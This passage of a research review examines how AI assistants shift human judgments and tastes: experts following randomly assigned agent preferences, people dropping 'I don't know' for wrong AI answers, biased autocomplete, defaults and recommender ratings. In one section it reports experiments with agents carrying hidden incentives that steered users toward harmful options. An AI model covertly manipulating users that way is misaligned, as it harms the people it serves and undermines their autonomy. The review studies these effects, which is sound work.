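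Salomons's participants saw their fellow players' first choices anonymously, but everyone's final choice appeared on a shared screen with a name beside it, so social pressure could have influenced their answers. Repeating the study with secret final choices would show how much of the 29 percent depends on those choices being public.

When all three agents in a chat disagreed with participants on a factual claim, the participants changed their opinions and became more confident. People who were only pretending to agree would have little reason to report greater confidence, so this suggests private acceptance. But people who resist an argument also become more confident in their original view, and average confidence doesn't distinguish them from people who were persuaded.

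### An AI's account of what someone values

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more dependent children. Without recommending either patient, the researchers told participants that an AI had assessed their values and found that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. There was no AI, and the assessments were random.

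In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read their assessment and then faced the same ten choices in a new order. The assessment made no detectable difference. In two further experiments, with 322 and 369 people, participants read an assessment before making any choices, which described them as caring more about one feature than the other. In the last experiment, some assessments were attributed to "expert psychologists". The table shows how often, on average, participants chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

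| Assessment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: cares more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: cares more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: cares more about life expectancy | Not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: cares more about dependents | Not tested | 42% |

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence that AI feedback can influence moral judgments, but their figures support this only weakly. No AI assessment produced a statistically significant difference from the control group. The closest was the rise from 45 to 56 percent in the second experiment (p = 0.056). In the third experiment, the same assessment was associated with a rise of 5 points, no larger than the gap between the two control groups, which had received no assessment. Only the psychologists' assessment about life expectancy had a clear effect,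 which was significantly stronger than that of the AI's assessment.

Some participants in the second experiment also said whether they agreed with their assessment. Those who disagreed when told they cared more about dependents chose the longer-lived patient 81 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those who disagreed when told they cared more about life expectancy. Chan and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison. Many people may have already known what they valued and recognized a false description.

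The assessment had no effect on people who had already made ten choices, and perhaps a small effect on people who had made none. This would fit Slovic's view that people construct some preferences while choosing, since a description of people's values should influence them most before those values have settled. But the wording of the assessments and the range of patients also changed between the first and second experiments, so the timing may not explain the difference.

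### From lines and forecasts to tastes

Adults in these experiments mostly follow machines on questions they find hard and that the machine might answer better. They have much less reason to do so on matters of taste, since even agreement among three agents is no better a guide to what Dana feels like eating than her own judgment. The smaller shifts on questions of values in Lee and Lee's experiment are consistent with this, although people still use facts to argue about policy preferences. Conformity rates from line tasks or income forecasts are therefore poor estimates of how often someone with a settled taste would give it up for an AI.

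Someone who has never tried either cuisine, by contrast, has to predict what she will enjoy. She may reasonably think that the agents can predict it better, especially if they have records of her past meals. Her situation is closer to the card game than to Asch's lines. An experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, described in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), suggests that machines can change what people like as well as what they say. People who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent showed a larger change in how much they liked a topic than people whom the robot addressed directly. Such a change would be a preference shift rather than suppression.

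Other people can influence a person's choices even when nobody knows better, as they did with "dived" and "dove". A machine could exert some of that pressure if people associate it with its owner. Vollmer and colleagues raise this possibility for robots, which usually belong to a person or an organization. For example, an employee might tell her company's AI travel assistant that she doesn't mind the cheap hotel only because she cares what her manager thinks.

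## What happens to a person's own view when the AI answers first?

In Salomons's card game, participants picked a drawing before they saw what the robots had picked. Many AI tools reverse this order. A search engine puts an AI summary above its results, and a coding agent may recommend a method before its user has considered which one she would choose. She may then never form her own view, or the AI's answer may shape it. Experiments on this problem have measured professional judgments, factual answers and opinions on public issues, but rarely tastes.

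### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this assumption and described the test in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the full results in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, which is working out from data whether one thing causes another. Each analyst used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to judge whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended what to do with the program.

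The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option an analyst's agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and was instructed not to distort the data and to back down if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the options, and *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report from Obozrevatel, gives the share of analysts who sided with their agent on each choice.

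| Choice | Options | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Two ways of weighting the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' productivity levels after adjustment, or compare how much their productivity changed | 82% |
| Farms to assess | The whole cooperative, or only the farms in the program | 81% |

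These are professional judgments, but some also depend on values. For example, whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost depends partly on whether land or money matters more.

On average, the analysts took the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the agent had had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the result as a gap of 72 percentage points, because about 86 percent of analysts chose an option when their agent favored it and about 14 percent did when their agent favored the alternative.

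Some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, they changed their choice in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed. Analysts evidently sometimes switched for other reasons, but the agent's disagreement accounts for most of the 60 percent.

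If the agent opposed about half of the stated views, analysts who had stated one ended up on its side about 77 percent of the time, the average of the 60 and 94 percent rates. The overall rate was 86 percent, so by this rough estimate, analysts who hadn't stated a view sided with the agent more than 86 percent of the time. Slovic's account of constructed preferences would predict this difference. But analysts weren't randomly assigned to state a view, and those who did may have known more about the subject.

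### The agent's route to the final recommendation

Another coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favor. When the agent favored expanding the program to all farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favored something else. If each group had about 25 analysts, that gap is four or five people.

Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of this size. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a test that covered all the possible recommendations, including an extension of the program. Its p-value was 0.037 in the simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which took the analysts' characteristics into account. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no influence, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they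 could detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double both values, and neither would be significant.

By this stage, the analysts had their own estimate of the program's effect and a target to compare it with, a productivity improvement of 3 to 4 percent. An analyst whose estimate was far above the target had little reason to listen to an agent that argued against expansion. With the agent's preference, the share of analysts who went against their own estimate rose by about 23 points, but this result wasn't significant either (p = 0.110).

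However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, where the agent had much more influence. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or discontinuing the program, using only the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those four choices. They were right 82 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. So the agent apparently influenced the outcome without persuading anyone about the recommendation itself. Similarly, if no Thai restaurant within ten minutes' walk had a table at seven, an assistant could keep Dana from choosing Thai food by persuading her to consider only restaurants that met those two conditions, even though she would choose freely among them.

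### Persuaded, or going along?

An analyst who follows an agent hasn't necessarily given up her own judgment. As TecnoAndroid points out, every option in the trial was reasonable, and accepting a convincing argument for a reasonable option doesn't make someone less autonomous. If an analyst thinks that both measures of productivity are about equally good, and that the agent usually has sound reasons for its advice, she should let its recommendation decide between them.

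If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued just as hard for the opposite option, and most analysts would probably have accepted that argument too. Its support for an option was therefore no evidence that the option was better. The arguments may have included points that the analyst hadn't considered, but she heard only one side. Her agreement may have been reasonable given what she knew, but the coin toss largely determined which option she agreed to.

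After the task, the analysts explained their choices. 77 percent repeated one of the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An analyst explaining why she measured yield per hectare would naturally give the reason without saying where she heard it, so leaving out the agent isn't necessarily a failure to give credit. There are also a limited number of arguments for that measure, and an analyst working alone would have used some of them, though that doesn't explain the answers that matched the agent's wording so closely.

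Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. As in the card game, people's reports did not reliably reflect how much a machine had influenced them.

Some analysts told the agent what they preferred and then dropped that view, so a failure to speak up can't explain their choices. The trial can't show whether they misstated their views, really changed their minds or sensibly agreed with the agent. The repeated arguments suggest that many analysts came to believe what they wrote, and analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. But someone who gave in to save effort would also need reasons to write down, and the agent had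 already supplied some. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". They could learn more by giving the same analysts a similar dataset a week later, without an agent, and seeing which options they chose.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers gave the agents strong preferences so that they could measure the influence. The agent may also have improved the analyses while steering them. Of the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, 6 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. Those working without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they were less experienced, so the agent may not explain the difference.

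Ordinary use could make people's choices more alike than they were in this experiment. The coin flips gave different analysts agents with different preferences, but people who use the same commercial model will usually meet the same preference. Suppose 100 research teams would have split evenly between two methods. If the model favors one of them and teams follow it as often as these analysts did, 86 teams will use that method. Readers would see what looks like broad agreement among independent experts, though much of it would come from one model.

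### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The analysts had to choose something, but in other situations a person can say that she doesn't know or hasn't decided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people still say so when an AI offers them an answer, using five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

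Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The questions tested knowledge rather than preferences, and people could leave one blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent a wrong answer.

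In the first experiment, 314 people either answered alone or could consult the AI on each question. Those who answered alone declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those with access to the AI declined 6 percent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored AI answers. This time, those who answered alone declined 44 percent of the questions, and those with access to the AI declined 3 percent.

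The other three experiments, with 812, 843 and 853 people, added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, participants also reported how confident they were. The fourth left out the confidence question, in case it had encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payments before every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

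| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people answered nearly every question but gave fewer correct answers in total. Some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the AI's wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who average their own estimate with an adviser's usually move only about a third of the way toward the adviser's, so deferring this much is unusual.

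Payment helped a little. It improved the accuracy of people with AI in the third, fourth and fifth experiments. It also made them consult the AI less often in the third (on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44) and fourth (4.53 instead of 5.27). Its effect on declining was weaker, with no significant change in the third experiment. In the fourth and fifth, people with AI declined about 6 points more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having an AI would reduce the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

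In the fifth experiment, the AI's wrong answers cost people money. Those who had the AI and were playing for money got 14 percent of questions right, declined 7 percent and got 79 percent wrong, losing an average of 39 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 4 cents, and anyone who had declined every question would have lost nothing.

### Did the AI change people's standards or their confidence?

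Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation, consistent with their confidence figures, is that people feel more confident with AI and so reach the same threshold more often. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

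Under these payments, a person should answer if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who is 74 percent sure should answer and someone who is 38 percent sure should decline. If the ratings roughly reflect how likely people thought they were to be right, people with AI used a sensible threshold but overestimated their chance of being right. The AI made them more confident, but it may not have changed how sure they needed to be before answering.

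The belief was also understandable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions on which this model would fail. The newer, stronger models GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly. A person who has had good answers from such systems might reasonably expect another one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right.

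On this reading, people in the experiments changed their minds because of bad information, which is informational conformity. They weren't withholding their views, since the AI made them answer more often, and their high confidence ratings are evidence against deliberate misstatement. Some may also have copied the AI's answer to get through a short paid survey with little effort. That would explain the drop in "I don't know" answers better than it explains the high confidence ratings.

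Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect on other subjects, and a person's own wishes might be one of them. If Dana hasn't decided what she feels like eating, "I'm not sure yet" accurately describes her preference, and it might lead her to think about it for a minute. If an assistant promptly suggests Italian, she could stop thinking sooner. Nobody has shown this, and the analogy is imperfect because "I'm not sure yet" can't be checked against a film.

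### Anchors

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number or answer they encounter, even an irrelevant one, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a rigged wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

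Expertise doesn't remove the effect. The Transmitter, a magazine about neuroscience, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. It also describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used software that marked suspicious areas. Six is a very small sample, but the result suggests that skilled people can miss things when software directs their attention.

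Unlike a roll of the dice, an AI's answer might be right, so a person who moves toward it may be anchoring, taking good advice or both. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to tell participants that the AI's answer was arbitrary and see whether they still moved toward it. Neither the trial with analysts nor the film questions included such a test.

The Transmitter raises the further problem that a person can reject all of a machine's suggestions and still end up thinking about different questions from the ones she began with. She is likely to notice that she rejected a suggestion, but she may not notice that it changed what she is thinking about. Counting how many suggestions people accept would miss this influence.

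### Opinions and autocomplete

In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested for this kind of influence in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about public issues, such as the death penalty. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favored one side. Participants then reported their own attitudes in a survey.

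People who had written with the assistant held attitudes closer to its position. Most had not noticed that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Attitudes shifted even among people who did not use the suggested text. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't help.

Many of the people who ignored the assistant's suggestions probably did so because they disagreed with them. That should make this group look less influenced than the average participant, which makes the shift in their attitudes more notable.

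To test whether the assistant had influenced people simply by telling them something new, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed other participants similar suggestions as ordinary text. This had a weaker effect than showing suggestions while people were writing their own sentences.

Of the four studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that people changed their minds. Participants reported their attitudes in a survey after they finished writing, so they had little reason to please the assistant, and silence can't explain why their attitudes moved in its direction. Reasonable persuasion can explain part of the change, but not why autocomplete had a larger effect than plain text. However, the study measured opinions, and an opinion on the death penalty, unlike a liking for Thai food, rests partly on factual beliefs, such as whether executions deter murder.

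### Acting first and believing afterwards

Two older theories explain how writing something could make a person believe it. Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and sometimes relieve it by changing a belief. Festinger and Carlsmith tested this in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, and some then agreed, for either $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable.

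Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger and Carlsmith explained that $20 was a good reason to lie, so the well-paid students felt little conflict. Those paid $1 had no such excuse and came to think the tasks hadn't been so bad.

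In *Self-Perception* (1967), Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. He argued that people often work out what they believe by observing what they do, much as they would infer a stranger's beliefs. A student who praises the tasks for 1 dollar concludes that he must have quite liked them, while a student paid 20 dollars concludes that he did it for the money.

The two theories make similar predictions, and psychologists argued about them for years. In *Dissonance and Self-Perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that dissonance applies when a person has said something she finds unacceptable, and self-perception applies when she has said something slightly different from her usual view but still acceptable to her.

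If that is right, self-perception fits autocomplete better. A writer who is mildly in favor of the death penalty accepts a suggestion that states the case more strongly than she would have. She then rereads the paragraph as her own and infers her opinion from it. The same could happen to an analyst who agrees to measure yield per hectare, spends an hour using that measure and then has to defend it. Dissonance would apply more to the analysts who first argued for one option and then carried out the other. Deciding that the agent had been right would remove the conflict.

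Both theories start from something the person has done, so they don't easily explain the people who ignored the suggested text. A suggestion might still have affected what they wrote in their own words. Someone who deletes half a sentence about deterrence may still write about deterrence herself, and then draw conclusions from her own paragraph. Or the suggestion may have brought certain reasons to mind and not others, in which case neither theory is needed. An experiment could test this by having some people read each suggestion and write nothing.

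These mechanisms matter for deciding whether the AI suppresses preferences. A person who repeats an AI's suggestion just to finish the task has misstated her view. If she then infers from her own words that she holds that view, her preference has changed. In a private survey afterwards, her answers would match what she said publicly, and researchers would record a change of mind. Only a measurement taken before she began the task could show that the change started as a misstatement.

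### Agents that work toward a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people decisions to make about money, such as what to buy, and about emotional matters, such as how to handle a conflict. Participants rated how much they favored each option, discussed the decision with an AI agent, and rated the options again.

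Each participant talked to one of three agents. The neutral agent aimed to benefit the user, the second had a hidden incentive to steer the user toward worse options, and the third had the same incentive along with a set of explicit psychological tactics. People who talked to either manipulative agent shifted toward harmful options substantially more often than people who talked to the neutral one. The hidden incentive was enough to produce this shift, and adding explicit tactics made little difference.

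Because this experiment collected ratings before and after the conversation, it can distinguish a changed preference from one that was never there better than the other three can. Rating the options first gave people a chance to form a view before the agent spoke, but many still came to favor a different option. The second ratings came soon after the conversation, so they can't show whether people would have gone back to their original choice the next day.

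The manipulative agents' influence doesn't count as reasonable persuasion either, at least from the outside, because they chose which option to promote without regard to the user's interests. But a participant may have thought she was taking good advice, as the analysts may have thought about their honest agent. People followed both the analysts' agent, which kept to the facts and argued for a defensible option, and the manipulative agents, which promoted an option that was bad for the user.

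### Does any of this apply to tastes?

The purchase decisions come closest to matters of taste, but some of the options were designed to be worse for the participant. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI assistant suggests something to eat or listen to before people have decided, and people privately rate what they want before and after the suggestion. Tests of anchoring and dissonance without AI give some idea of what the results might be.

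Anchors can influence how much people will pay for things they simply like. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price and say whether they would pay it for products such as wine and chocolates. The students then stated the most they would pay, and those with high digits offered considerably more. However, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), so a suggestion won't necessarily change every taste by a large amount. A price is also only part of a taste, since a student could be unsure what a bottle of wine is worth to her and still know that she prefers red.

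Accepting an option may also make a person like it more. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them all again. Ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, as dissonance theory predicts. If this also happens when a machine makes the suggestion, agreeing to Italian food might make Dana like it slightly more.

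In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen found a flaw in experiments that ask people to rate products, choose between two they rated equally, and rate them again. Ratings are imprecise, and a person seldom likes two products equally even if she gives them the same rating. Her choice reveals which one she already preferred, and her second ratings will tend to reflect that preference. The gap between the two products' ratings would therefore widen even if choosing had not changed her preferences. An experiment on AI suggestions would avoid this problem by assigning the suggestion at random, as the trial with analysts did.

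## How do defaults and recommendations change the tastes people report?

Long before chat assistants, researchers ran experiments that randomly varied which option a form pre-selected or which rating a recommender system showed beside a song. The experiments on defaults mostly cover practical choices, such as savings plans, insurance and organ donation. Those on recommenders are closer to Dana's dinner because they cover tastes in films, television, music and jokes, but the researchers rarely asked people beforehand what they wanted.

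### Why defaults stick

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) describes three reasons why Dana might keep her assistant's default booking at the Italian restaurant. Objecting takes effort. She may also see the default as an endorsement, assuming the assistant had a good reason to pick this restaurant. Finally, she may feel that the table is already hers, so switching to Thai food would seem like a loss. Psychologists call this sense of ownership *endowment*.

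These reasons affect her preference differently. If only the effort of switching stops her, she still wants Thai food, and the default has kept her from expressing that. If she takes the default as advice, it may be reasonable for her to accept it. The endowment effect could make her value the Italian table more than she did before, which would change her preference.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, the average difference between the opt-out and opt-in groups was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). The results varied widely, with a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in 10 and a negative effect in 2. Defaults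 had a larger effect on consumer purchases than on other choices, perhaps because people hold preferences about products less firmly.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have activated each of the three reasons. Studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment found larger effects, while effort made no detectable difference. Effort probably matters more than these ratings suggest. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, though governments sometimes vary this a great deal. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by checking a box, and later required a notarized statement. A broader meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), compared six kinds of intervention and found the largest effect (d = 0.52) for those that changed how much effort a choice took.

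*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment that compared opt-in and opt-out defaults with a third condition, in which participants had to choose without a default. When donating was the default, 82 percent chose to donate, compared with 42 percent when not donating was the default and 79 percent when there was no default. The opt-out result was therefore close to the result without a default, while the opt-in result was 37 percentage points lower. Some of that gap presumably came from people who wanted to donate but never got around to saying so. Some may also have come from people who formed a preference only because they had to choose.

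### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Critics replied that journals are more likely to publish studies in which nudges worked. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and got an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

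Both critiques leave open the possibility that defaults work. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for the category of nudges that includes defaults was 0.12 (range 0 to 0.43), and they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large, consistent effects but named defaults as an exception.

In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) object to averaging the 447 effects at all, because the average of very different results doesn't help predict any one of them. The effects include a cafeteria experiment in which customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions (d = 3.08), and an online experiment in which people chose vegetarian dishes less often when the menu put them in a separate section (d = −0.24).

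The debate was still going in September 2026, when Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* traced the near-zero averages to the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve centers near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire, and because 91 percent of published estimates are positive, researchers must have left most of those failures unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, so the data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

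Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for publication bias in research on defaults. In one check, studies with larger effects appeared to be missing, and filling them in raised the estimated effect from 0.68 to 0.80. Such checks are unreliable when results vary this much, so the higher estimate may not be more accurate.

More recent work points to smaller and less predictable effects. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (2025), Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues report that nudge experiments registered in advance had an average effect of d = 0.23. They also describe a default experiment that found a significant effect in 10 of 11 groups of participants, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. Defaults can also backfire. Fewer people attended a colonoscopy when a clinic mailed them a prescheduled appointment than when they had to make their own. *Framing the Default*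 (2024) found that defaults had little or no effect on decisions about changing jobs and taking medication.

Reviews of behavior-change programs in general, many of which don't use defaults, have also lowered their estimates of the programs' effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 6,327 randomized trials and found an average effect size of 0.17, which fell to 0.06 after correction. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that climate programs without financial incentives had an effect.

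Whether a default suppresses people's preferences depends mostly on whose choices it changes. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), how susceptible a person is to a nudge depends on whether she already wanted the option it favors. If so, an Italian default would mostly capture diners who were undecided or already leaning toward Italian, and would less often override someone set on Thai food. An assistant that knows its user can also pick a different default for each person, so more people would accept the default because more of them would already want it.

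### Stars that pull

Many recommender systems predict how much a user will like something and display the prediction as a star rating. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review their experiments on how seeing these predictions affects users' own ratings. Participants saw a predicted rating for an item, such as a television show or a joke, then watched or read it and rated it themselves. The researchers made up some of the predictions and randomly raised or lowered others that came from a real recommender system.

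Raising the predicted rating shown to people by one star, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised their own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared for films, television shows, songs and jokes, and it appeared both when people were remembering something they had seen long ago and when they had just finished it. Adomavicius and colleagues call it *preference pollution*, because designers normally assume that a rating given afterwards depends only on the experience.

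Participants who gain nothing from an accurate rating might copy the number on the screen, but the effect also appears when money is at stake. In another set of experiments, people could buy songs at a price they named, from 0 to 99 cents, after listening to a required sample of each. One extra star in the displayed prediction raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20 percent.

Uncertainty can't fully explain these results. Someone asked about a film from last year may have to guess how much she liked it and anchor on the number she sees, but someone who has just heard a joke should know whether it was funny. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest that the prediction may put people in a good or bad mood towards the item before they experience it, or remind them of the parts that fit the prediction. They also suggest that people may trust the system enough to treat its number as evidence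 of the "correct" rating.

The format of a predicted rating has some effect on how much it shifts people's own ratings toward it. When people answered in stars, graphical displays influenced their ratings less than numbers did, though none of the seven displays in one study removed the effect. Average ratings from other users influenced people about as much as personalized predictions did, and showing both together had no more influence than showing only one.

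In a further experiment, showing people a list of top recommendations without ratings had no discernible effect on how they later rated the items. When the list included predicted ratings, the usual effect came back. This suggests that much of the effect is on what people report rather than on how much they enjoy the items. If people liked a song more because a system had chosen it for them, telling them so should have raised their ratings even without a number. However, "one of your top picks" may be a weaker signal than five stars. Going by these results, an assistant that predicts Dana will give the Italian restaurant 4.5 stars would influence her review more than one that only recommends it.

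### When the rating trains the next recommendation

Recommender systems learn from the ratings they collect. If users see a predicted rating and shift their own rating towards it, the system is partly learning from its own prediction.

Suppose Dana would give an Italian restaurant 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction pulls her rating up by 0.35 stars, she reports 3.35. The system compares that rating with its prediction and records an error of 0.65 stars, about a third less than its real error of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.

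If the system then predicts 3.35 for a similar restaurant, Dana reports about 3.12, and the time after that about 3.04. If the system instead predicts the average of all her past ratings, the error shrinks more slowly, and after ten ratings the prediction is still 0.09 stars too high. In this simple case, polluted ratings delay the correction of an error but don't prevent it, as long as each star of error in the prediction shifts her rating by well under one star.

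A prediction that is too low can go uncorrected for much longer. If the system wrongly predicts that Dana would give a Thai restaurant 2 stars, it won't recommend the restaurant, so she may never eat there or rate it. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that recommenders mostly collect ratings for the items they show, and that a missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item. Dana then appears in the data to like Italian food and have no interest in Thai, even though the system never recommended a Thai restaurant to her.

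A user's inflated rating also affects other people, since many systems predict one person's tastes from the ratings of similar users. A seller could exploit this by getting the system to display ratings that are too high, which would raise the ratings users then give. Some users also distort the data by clicking strategically to steer a recommender.

### Faces seen for two seconds

In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) compared open recommendations with hidden ones. For their first experiment, they recruited 441 people on Twitter and gave them a sham personality test. Everyone received the same vague profile, which most took for a fairly accurate description of themselves. Participants then saw photographs of eight fictional politicians for two seconds each and rated their willingness to vote for each one from 1 to 9.

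For about half of the participants, four of the photographs carried a "+90% compatibility" badge. These participants preferred the politicians with badges (d = 0.56). The rest saw no badges and rated the same two sets of politicians about equally.

In the second experiment, with 218 people, Agudo and Matute tried to influence votes covertly. People tend to like what is familiar, so the researchers showed participants four of the faces four times each before asking for any ratings. The familiar faces averaged 4.45 and the new ones 4.34, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Two later experiments used five exposures and added fictional dating partners. Open recommendations were more effective for politicians, while familiarity was more effective for dates.

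People may think that an algorithm can match them with a politician but can't identify whom they find attractive. That would fit the view that people have less reason to defer to a machine on matters of taste. It would also mean that an influence can affect people's tastes because it doesn't look like advice.

These participants were judging strangers after a two-second look, so they were forming preferences on the spot. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a badge could change people's votes for a politician they already know. Participants may also have taken the badge as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Familiarity gives a much weaker hint, so when it changes ratings, the change is harder to explain as compliance.

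### When the taste itself moves

Castro and colleagues' model of communication with an AI keeps tastes fixed. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model tastes that change with each recommendation. They assume *biased assimilation*, meaning that a recommendation moves people's tastes towards things they already like somewhat and away from things they dislike.

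The model describes both a person's taste, p, and an item, q, as lists of numbers of the same length. For films, let the first number stand for how funny a film is and the second for how frightening, with negative values for films that are gentle and reassuring. The person's *affinity* for a film, written p·q, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. After she watches the film, her taste becomes

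new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q

The number η sets how impressionable she is. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the model rescales the result so that p always has a length of 1, which means only the direction of her taste matters.

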